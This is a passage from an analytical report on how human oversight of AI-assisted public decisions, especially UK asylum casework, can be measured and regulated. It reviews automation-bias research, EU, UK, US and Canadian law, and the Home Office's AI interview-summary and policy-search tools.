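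### False reassurance

Green argues that ineffective review can be harmful, because the promise of review makes people accept tools they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The court was worried about errors, bias and due process, but it let judges use the program in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion and saw a list of warnings about it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning undermines itself, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and a score that does change sentences has the influence the court was worried about.

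Review can also shift blame to the people with the least power over the system. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed poor detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the detective, because they had decided the police should use it.

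Green supports this argument with examples and does not compare agencies that promise human review with agencies that don't, so it is unclear how often review has this effect. Allegheny County also cited its workers' discretion when it defended its tool, and those workers did correct many errors. The reassurance is false only when review does not work. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that it works before they adopt a tool, but for contested decisions it is hard to say what that evidence would be.

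### When is following advice a mistake?

To observe over-reliance directly, a researcher has to find cases in which a person followed wrong advice. Suppose a caseworker accepts an AI's recommendation to refuse an applicant asylum. If nobody can establish whether the applicant should get asylum, the researcher can't show that the caseworker relied on the AI too much. The caseworker may have clicked "accept" without reading the file, or read all of it and reached the same conclusion. Under-reliance, which means ignoring good advice, is just as hard to observe.

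Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain why automation bias would be hard to prove in the courts that will have to enforce Europe's AI law, which mentions the bias by name. Proving a psychological bias normally takes many observations, but a lawsuit is usually about one failure of oversight. An agency could recreate the conditions in an experiment, but this would probably cost too much and take too long, and somebody would still have to know what the unbiased decision was.

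Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the last problem with an AI that selects people for job interviews. Its developer considers the results fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The AI picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, which fails the test. The employer may still think the selection was fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, which in Europe has relied less on statistics. A manager who approved the list made a mistake by the developer's standard, but perhaps not by the employer's or the court's. Laux and Ruschemeier add that court rulings have no ground truth outside legal procedure. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including what the overseers knew about automation bias and how long they spent on each decision.

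Some researchers avoid the need for a ground truth by counting how often people agree with the AI. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias this way. But people also agree with advice when they would have made the same decision without it. A better measure has to compare their decisions with and without the advice.

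### What an agency can measure

An agency can measure how much AI advice influences caseworkers without knowing which decisions are right. It gives the same files to two randomly chosen groups of caseworkers and shows only one group the AI's recommendations. Suppose that in files where the AI recommends refusal, caseworkers grant asylum 70% of the time without the advice and 45% of the time with it. The advice has lowered the grant rate by 25 percentage points. This does not show which rate is better, or whether caseworkers thought about the advice or just deferred to it. The 25 points are also a net change, so the advice might have turned 30 grants into refusals and five refusals into grants in every hundred decisions.

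The same test shows whether advice makes decisions more consistent. If those percentages were for Miriam's file alone, two randomly chosen caseworkers would disagree 42% of the time without the advice (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and 49.5% with it (2 × 0.45 × 0.55). The advice would have made the outcome depend slightly more on who got the file. Advice with a stronger influence could make decisions more consistent. If only 5% of caseworkers granted asylum after seeing it, two of them would disagree less than 10% of the time, but most of them might be repeating the AI's mistake.

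*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected real bail cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares the judge's decisions with the system's recommendations, which were either cash bail or release on a signature. They matched about 70% of the time when the judge had not seen the recommendation and about 76% when the judge had. Most of the agreement in the second group would therefore have happened anyway, so the 76% figure alone is not evidence that the judge deferred to the system. The recommendations did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy in identifying people who would miss court or commit a crime.

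An AI tool's influence on decisions can change over time, so a single test soon after launch may mislead. Stevenson (2018), cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually went back to their earlier habits.

If the agency varies a detail about the claimant as well as the advice, it can also test for selective adherence. Caseworkers who follow the same recommendation more often for one of two otherwise identical claimants are treating like cases differently, which is wrong whatever the right answer is. Selective adherence is therefore easier to prove than automation bias in contested decisions. However, the agency must choose a detail that should make no difference, which is difficult in asylum cases, where even age and nationality can be relevant.

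Reviewers can catch some errors by checking the file. For example, an AI summary might say that police held Miriam for three days when the transcript says three weeks. An agency can plant errors like this in test files and count how many the reviewers find. It should also count how often they wrongly change true statements, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. This test doesn't measure how common errors are in real summaries, and real errors may be harder to find, such as the omission of Miriam's explanation about the calendar. A reviewer could also catch every wrong date without considering whether dates should matter so much.

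Time records can show that a review was too quick to be careful, but they can't show that a longer review was careful. A caseworker who had a file open for 40 minutes may have been studying it or doing something else.

Override rates are hard to interpret. If caseworkers reject only 2% of recommendations, they may be deferring to the AI, or its advice may be good. Some official guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. Green objects that an agency should fix or abandon a tool that needs frequent correction. Caseworkers could also easily meet a minimum override rate by rejecting recommendations at random.

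It is more useful to look at which recommendations officials override, and for whom. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release people and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. This pattern is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself, because defendants with the same score can differ in ways the score leaves out.

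### Attention and skill when AI agents do more of the work

Reviewing one recommendation is simpler than overseeing an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself. In Miriam's case, an agent might search reports about her country, pick out passages, compare her two interviews and draft the decision letter. Its worst mistake might be never opening a report on raids against unregistered churches, and the caseworker could not tell this from the finished letter.

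In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. Agents produce plans, searches and intermediate results faster than people can read them. They also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem called approval fatigue. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose track of what the system is doing and get out of practice. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar effect an irony of automation, because operators are least prepared to take over when they are most needed.

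Some recent evidence comes from programming. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky even in programming, where tests can catch many mistakes, and a caseworker has no such test for a refusal letter. Their position paper, however, relies partly on developers' own reports and on early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It does not measure how quickly officials lose their skills.

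Mitchell and colleagues suggest training overseers to recognise fatigue, rotating them between tasks and adding deliberate pauses to the software. A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but that people preferred designs without this step. An agency could check for decline by repeating the planted-error test every few months and comparing caseworkers who use the agent with a group who still prepare whole files themselves.

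Poor oversight may also affect later models, because developers commonly use human feedback to train AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this training could reinforce the effects of weak oversight. If tired caseworkers approved letters that gave too much weight to muddled dates, and a developer trained the next model on those approvals, it would learn to produce similar letters. In programming, such a fault might eventually show up as software that doesn't work, but in asylum decisions the main sign would be a higher refusal rate, which the agency might mistake for better detection of false claims.

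## What does the law require of the human overseer?

Laws on human oversight mostly regulate who the reviewer is, what the reviewer understands and what the reviewer has the power to change. Such rules can work for contested decisions. Miriam's lawyer could show that a caseworker had no training, or no authority to reject the AI's recommendation, without first proving that Miriam had told the truth. But an agency could meet all of these rules with reviewers who miss most errors, as people in the experiments often did.

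### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If Miriam had claimed asylum in Germany, the company that built a credibility tool would be the provider and the asylum office would be the deployer. The Act's human oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These include tools that help authorities examine asylum claims and assess the reliability of evidence, although a tool that only does preparatory work may fall outside the category.

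The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
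- stop the system safely.

An inspector could check several of these requirements without knowing who deserves asylum. They could press the stop button to see whether it works, and use a dummy file to see whether the software lets a caseworker reject a recommendation. They could also test whether caseworkers understand the system's outputs, because there is a correct answer about what an output means even if there is none about what Miriam's treatment amounts to. For example, a caseworker has misread a credibility score of 40 if they think it means that 60% of similar claimants lied, when the score measures something else.

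Anomalies are harder to diagnose. If refusals double after a software update, staff can see the change but may not be able to tell which version was wrong. The duty about automation bias is weak because it covers only awareness, and a person can know about a bias and still have it. The article also lets overseers override the system but doesn't specify when they should.

The EU AI Act's strictest check applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The Act requires a second person to confirm a face match, which has a ground truth, but not an assessment of credibility, on which two caseworkers may well disagree.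 A second caseworker could not prove the first one wrong, but would reveal any disagreement.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the asylum office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The office must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk. It must tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These logs are valuable where outcomes are missing, since they may show how long a caseworker spent on a file and what she changed, but an appeal can easily take longer than six months.

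Neither article sets a minimum time for a review, so the provider can supply a good override button and the office can set a daily target that leaves no time to use it. A court might still decide that such an office had failed to support its overseers.

These duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes asylum, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

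### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this rule to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Under Article 22, an organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

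An agency can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having someone sign off on an automated decision. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than token, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. Accepting that argument would have left the woman with little protection, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the lender did not know how the score had been calculated. The German court that referred the case had found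 that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

This test doesn't require a correct answer, because it depends on how much the score influenced the decision. Suppose asylum officials refuse 95% of claimants with low credibility scores. To know how strongly they draw on the score, a court would need to compare them with colleagues who read the same files without it. Few claimants could arrange that experiment, so the court would probably have to rely on the 95% alone, even though the officials might have refused nearly as many without the score. The ruling sets no threshold for influence. It also concerned a numerical score, so it is unclear how the test applies to a summary or draft letter that influences the official without giving a number.

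In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person's data. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer. With such an explanation, Miriam could learn that the two dates had lowered her score. She could then argue that they should count for less, though the explanation would not determine how much they should count.

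### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide safeguards. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

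Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, which include religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Most asylum claims depend on such facts. To refuse Miriam's claim automatically, the Home Office would need either her explicit consent or both a law that requires or authorises the decision and a recognised reason of substantial public interest. A contract could also justify such a decision in other settings, but not in her case.

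When the law allows an automated decision, Article 22C requires safeguards that let people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved. For example, a claimant whose caseworker read the file and then followed the software would have to rely on other law to get information about the decision. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to overstate how much its reviewers contribute.

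*The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that the Act that introduced these articles does not define "meaningful". Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to rule out five-minute approvals or to accept them. Government departments make many of these decisions, so ministers would partly be setting the test for their own staff.

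The most detailed account so far is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, updated on 31 March 2026. The ICO expects the reviewer to be trained, to consider the relevant data and to have the discretion and authority to change the decision. The review must come before the decision takes effect. The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved, and must make sure that a person is involved in every case, because spot checks leave some decisions without human involvement. The guidance was apparently still a draft in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO is also preparing a statutory code, which it would take into account when enforcing the law.

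An auditor could check most of these conditions from training records, job descriptions and the order of log entries. It is harder to establish whether the reviewer really considered the data, but the auditor could compare her written reasons with the file. If she refused Miriam because of the dates and never mentioned the explanation about the calendar, she probably did not consider that explanation properly, whether or not the refusal was right.

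The draft also says that designing or building a system doesn't count as human involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. This protects Miriam by stopping an agency from citing a committee meeting two years earlier as oversight of her case. But a careful public choice of what the system should look for doesn't count either, even though that choice may affect more claimants than any caseworker does.

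The ICO does not regard a system as making a decision if it only applies a rule that a person has already set. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept. If the same reasoning covered a rule that refused every claim made more than three months after arrival, software could apply it to Miriam, who waited five months, without triggering the safeguards. The distinction gives agencies a reason to replace judgement with crude rules, though a court might well refuse to extend it to asylum, since refusing protection has much graver effects than refusing a card.

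Separate rules apply to the police and other law enforcement bodies. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, they can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may not know about this review and so may be unable to correct a mistake in the file.

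Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger protection, and its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission and enough time to act on that view.

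The word "objective" is hard to apply to the meaning of persecution. Independence is easier to test, because an agency can have caseworkers record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation, then check how often and why they change it. The committee's proposals are not law. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

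### Duties that are older than AI

British courts developed other rules for officials long before AI became a concern. These rules apply whether or not a decision counts as solely automated, so they can help a claimant who loses the Article 22C safeguards because a caseworker was just involved enough in the decision.

One legal requirement is that officials with discretion must not "fetter" it by following a policy so rigidly that they allow no exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for any item that cost less than £25, so it refused one to a company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal because the ministry could have a policy as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say.

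As with the £25 limit, caseworkers could start from an AI recommendation if they were willing to depart from it for a good reason. If 4,000 claimants explained a discrepancy in their dates and the recommendation to refuse stood every time, a court could suspect that caseworkers were not considering the explanations, without deciding which claimants were honest. The argument needs some adjustment for asylum, because the state must recognise anyone who meets the conditions and has no discretion to refuse them. Miriam's lawyer might do better to argue that the caseworker ignored relevant evidence, though the fault would be much the same.

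Officials must also take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know. This duty comes from a 1976 ruling about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but it had little time to select pupils for them, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers' help.

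Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this duty to AI advice. (He is not the Huq who wrote about a right to a human decision.) He argues that when AI materially influences a decision, officials should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far they must go would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson gives councils similar advice in *AI in local decision making old duties new risks*, warning that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the key inputs came from or how good they are.

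Lord Diplock's first question is especially useful where there is no ground truth. If a developer trained an asylum tool on past refusals, the tool estimates what earlier officials would have decided. The legal test is whether Miriam faces a reasonable likelihood of persecution. An official who treats the tool's estimate as the answer has asked the wrong question, and a court can see that from the tool's documentation alone.

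The second question is harder to apply. A tool that judges persecution has no error rate, so "reliability" has to mean something else. The official could ask how often the tool's summaries leave out or change facts, and whether it gives the same advice when someone rewords the question. It would also help to know how much weight the tool gives to discrepancies and who chose that weight.

Courts give public authorities wide discretion over how much to inquire before making a decision. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI, and suggests closer scrutiny where a system threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate,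 because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about that system may become essential to a rational decision. He can cite a 2019 immigration ruling, *Balajigari*, which held that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have all the relevant information.

Samiul Huq's position would work well if judges agreed that tests of omissions and consistency were essential. An agency could reply that reasonable people disagree about which tests matter when accuracy can't be measured, and that reply might succeed under the existing standard. It would be less likely to succeed under Craig's approach. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) already applies these public law duties to real asylum tools.

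### The United States and Canada

A White House budget office memorandum issued in April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for American federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This can include systems whose decisions a person oversees, whereas in Britain adding a reviewer can take a system outside the rules. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing, for instance if they would seriously obstruct important work.

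Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. Officials complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels, according to how serious, lasting and reversible its effects could be. Systems at the lower two levels can decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Because the levels depend on these effects rather than on error rates, officials can use them even when people disagree about the right decision. For example, sending someone back to a country where she may face prison is hard to reverse, whether or not people agree that it is right. However, a person could still make the final decision by quickly accepting the system's recommendation.

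### What the rules share and what they leave open

The rules have a good deal in common, despite their different triggers.

| Rule | When it applies | What it expects of the person | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 for asylum | Competence, training, authority, support and an understanding of the system | How long a review should take, and when to override |
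| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions, including scores that others draw on strongly | Authority and competence to change the result | How much influence is "strong" |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | In the draft guidance: training, authority, the relevant data and a review before the decision takes effect | What "meaningful" means in law |
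| Fettering and *Tameside* | Public decisions, with or without AI | Willingness to make exceptions, and enough information | How much an official must ask about the AI |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Training and the ability to intervene | What oversight is suitable |
| Canada's directive | Federal systems that make or support administrative decisions | Making the final decision at the upper two levels | How far the person may rely on the system |

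Authority to reject the system's recommendations is the clearest common requirement and the easiest to check on paper. But a caseworker who has this authority may avoid using it if each rejection means an extra form and a conversation with her manager. An inspector would need to look at what happened to staff who disagreed with the system.

An asylum caseworker rarely learns which claimants told the truth, so it is less clear whether she is competent. Her agency has to show her competence indirectly, through her training, her knowledge of asylum law and the quality of the reasons she gives for her decisions.

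The rules cover time in the least detail. The British draft specifies when the review must happen, but none of the rules specifies how long it should last. A fixed minimum would be crude because some files are simple, but an agency that allows five minutes for a file that takes an hour to read can't plausibly claim that its reviewers consider the relevant data.

The rules on AI and data protection also treat all overrides alike, whatever the reason for them. A caseworker might override a recommendation because the AI misread the transcript, or because she has her own view of what counts as persecution. Article 14 and the British draft guidance require that she be able to override it in both cases. Only the older public law, which requires officials to act on relevant reasons and within the statute, gives a court grounds to accept the first override and question the second.

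## What happened when the UK asylum system adopted AI summaries?

One of the Home Office's two AI tools for asylum caseworkers summarises the claimant's interview, and the other answers questions about the country she fled. Neither gives caseworkers a recommendation to override, so they still have to decide whether to believe her.

### The two tools

A claimant like Miriam tells her story in an interview, which staff record and type up. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the caseworker who decides the claim may not be the person who interviewed her. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) turns the transcript into a short document, which the caseworker uses to learn the case or recall it. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat interface that caseworkers use before the interview and again while writing the decision. Miriam's caseworker could ask it how her country treats unregistered churches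 and get an answer based on the Home Office's notes about that country.

Both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by Open Rights Group. The group is a digital rights organisation that wants to ban AI from immigration decisions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

The Home Office first tried the tools in 2024, comparing caseworkers who had them with those who did not. It published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

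| | Case summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| In general use | From 27 April 2026 | By July 2025 |

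### What the pilots measured

The 23-minute saving was a 32% reduction, which implies that caseworkers spent about 49 minutes reviewing a transcript instead of 72. Policy search saved them about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while writing the decision. The Home Office treats these figures only as an indication, because caseworkers reported the times themselves and it chose units that were available rather than typical.

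The savings have not clearly led to faster decisions. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' analysis of official data since April 2026. Compared with the same period in 2025, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Changes in staffing or in the mix of claims could explain these figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed decisions.

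Before the pilot caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists read them all and removed the 9% they considered inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show whether caseworkers would notice a faulty summary. For the policy search tool, the evaluation reports only users' opinions and no error rate. Users said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

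Caseworkers had mixed views of the summaries. Only 26 answered the survey. Of these, 77% said a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. In the policy search survey, two of 39 people (5%) lacked confidence in the tool's accuracy.

The evaluators also interviewed 11 caseworkers about the summaries, and none thought a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people in the experiments on risk scores often did not realise that a score had changed how they decided.

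### How the evaluators judged quality

The Home Office concluded that neither tool made decisions better or worse. Reviewers had examined a sample of decisions from each group and recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. They "sustained" a similar proportion in both groups, which apparently means they judged those decisions sound.

The evaluation does not give the proportions or the number of decisions in the sample. Even if the reviewers had marked all 429 cases in the summary pilot and passed about half, chance alone could have produced a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the groups, so a real effect of that size could have gone undetected.

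A bigger sample would not have shown whether the decisions were right, because a reviewer knows no more than the caseworker about whether police detained Miriam. The reviewer could approve either a refusal or a grant, as long as the caseworker had decided carefully.

The marking may not even measure care reliably. According to *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspectorate's report on decision quality (Tuckett, 2026), senior caseworkers check how well the specialists mark decisions. Only 38% of these checks were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, and the figure was even lower the year before, when the summary pilot took place. Inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions met the quality standard, while the Home Office's figure was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. The Home Office also planned to use the label "correct decisions with errors" for some decisions it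 used to count as unsatisfactory.

Tuckett's report also shows that asylum decisions could be poor for reasons unrelated to AI. A Home Office team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum in 2025 and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision. The department had hired hundreds of caseworkers without testing them for the skills the job required, and those who left had typically stayed about 11 months. A clear summary could help inexperienced caseworkers, but they are also less likely to notice when it leaves out something important.

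### Checks after the rollout

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases, and 45 (22%) failed. They checked 56 of the summaries a second time, and 30 failed again. Counting only those 30 as faulty gives a failure rate of 15%, still above the pilot's 9%.

However, the specialists used different criteria after the rollout. According to the department's explanation of its marking form, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail for low relevance alone. The pilot removed summaries for missing information, so the two failure rates are not directly comparable.

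Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries written in those months. If they chose the 203 at random, that is enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate. But with so few checked, only the caseworker could have caught a mistake in nearly every claimant's summary. Illingworth says caseworkers sent seven reports in four months to the inbox for problems with summaries. If 15% of roughly 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers could have reported about 10,000. They may have noticed many of these without reporting them, or they may have missed them.

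There are fewer checks on policy search. In April 2026 ministers said experts were still testing it, but by August the experts had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network. The inspectorate had earlier found that its "effectiveness and reliability were varied", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

### Does a summary influence the decision?

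Ministers say the tools cannot decide a claim. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, called ACS "an aid to case working" in *Asylum*, a written answer to an MP on 28 April (Norris, 2026). He said caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document submitted in support of a claim. These checks do not assess the accuracy of the summary.

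Three barristers questioned this position in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. They stress that both tools write new text instead of pointing to passages in the original. A summary therefore determines which facts the caseworker sees first, and it may lose details from the middle of a long transcript or miss what a claimant only implied. The barristers suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries, because the tool would save little time if they had to check each one against the full transcript. A caseworker who relied on a summary could make an unlawful decision by failing to consider relevant evidence that the summary left out.

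The barristers accept that there is no such problem if the caseworker properly considers the whole transcript, and they see no sign that caseworkers are letting the tools make their decisions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what caseworkers do in practice. The Home Office could reply that a summary makes the transcript easier to follow and so quicker to read, and some pilot users described it as a refresher. But the evaluation recorded only how long caseworkers spent, so it can't show whether they read faster or skipped pages.

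A summary may also influence a caseworker who reads every page. If it opens with "inconsistent dates", the caseworker may read the transcript looking for more inconsistencies. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) argues that having a person sign off the final decision does not address this influence. It adds that caseworkers are not required to check the AI's text against the source. This is compatible with Norris's answer, because a caseworker can read both documents without comparing them. The pilots could not measure this influence because the caseworkers with and without summaries worked on different cases.

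The barristers suggest instead a tool that labels the transcript and lists the paragraphs on a topic such as torture. This index would still involve choices about what to list, but it would direct the caseworker to the claimant's own words. The pilot summaries did not include references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the tool technically simple.

Alsherif and Deen say the opinion found the tools "likely unlawful", but most of its conclusions depend on what safeguards exist. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling. Its firmest criticism is that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tools.

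### What applicants are told

Miriam can get the transcript and recording of her interview, but she would not see the summary or learn that AI had written one. Illingworth reports that Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August 2026 that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims. Replying to an earlier freedom of information request, the Home Office said that the summary is only an additional aid and that the caseworker must still review the full transcript.

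The barristers argue that fairness entitles applicants to know about the tools and see their output. They also think that withholding the summaries breaches data protection law. Their practical argument is strong, since Miriam would notice immediately if the summary left out her explanation about the calendar. Sending out every summary could use up much of the time the tool saves, because many applicants would need a translation and time to reply.

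The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt, the instructions that tell the model how to summarise an interview, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse. The barristers find the refusal hard to understand. Outsiders can't tell whether the prompt asks for inconsistencies but not for the claimant's explanations, which would affect thousands of cases.

MPs have had limited success in getting more information. When one asked about error rates, Norris repeated the pilot figures and said the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had agreed the methods. In another answer, Norris said policy search had no standard operating procedure, but that caseworkers had received comprehensive training in it. Another minister, Tapp (2026), said in the answer *Asylum* that the Home Office had not confirmed whether it would publish its data protection assessments of the tools. Open Rights Group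 has since obtained redacted versions. Neither tool is on the government's public register of algorithms, though Illingworth quotes the Home Office as saying it is completing its records retrospectively.

The government has not agreed to an independent audit. In October 2026 Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend both tools. Bot Mutiny reported that the borders inspectorate had asked the group for information while choosing its inspection topics for 2027. It also reported that the Home Office had promised to publish updated evaluations.

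### What a caseworker can check

Miriam's caseworker can use the transcript to check whether the summary includes both dates, the three weeks in custody and the bribe. But without page references, finding these details in the transcript could take much of the 23 minutes the tool is supposed to save.

Omissions are harder to judge, because a short summary of 50 pages has to leave out nearly everything. Suppose the summary says, "The claimant changed the date of the raid from March to May." Miriam did give those two dates in that order, but the sentence leaves out the calendar, and "changed" suggests that she altered her story. A caseworker who thinks muddled dates are a sign of lying may find the sentence adequate, while one who accepts her explanation would call it seriously misleading. Their disagreement about the summary would come from their disagreement about Miriam.

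The transcript may also be incomplete. Tuckett's inspectors found interviewers who asked claimants to keep their answers short or failed to explore important facts, and most caseworkers they surveyed thought interviews were too short. If an interviewer had cut Miriam off before she mentioned the calendar, even an accurate summary would omit it. A caseworker who suspected this could ask her for more information, but neither the summary nor the transcript would show what was missing.

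Even with a complete transcript and an accurate summary, the caseworker knows only what Miriam said about March and May, and still has to decide whether to believe her.

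## How can an agency be held to account when its results cannot be measured?

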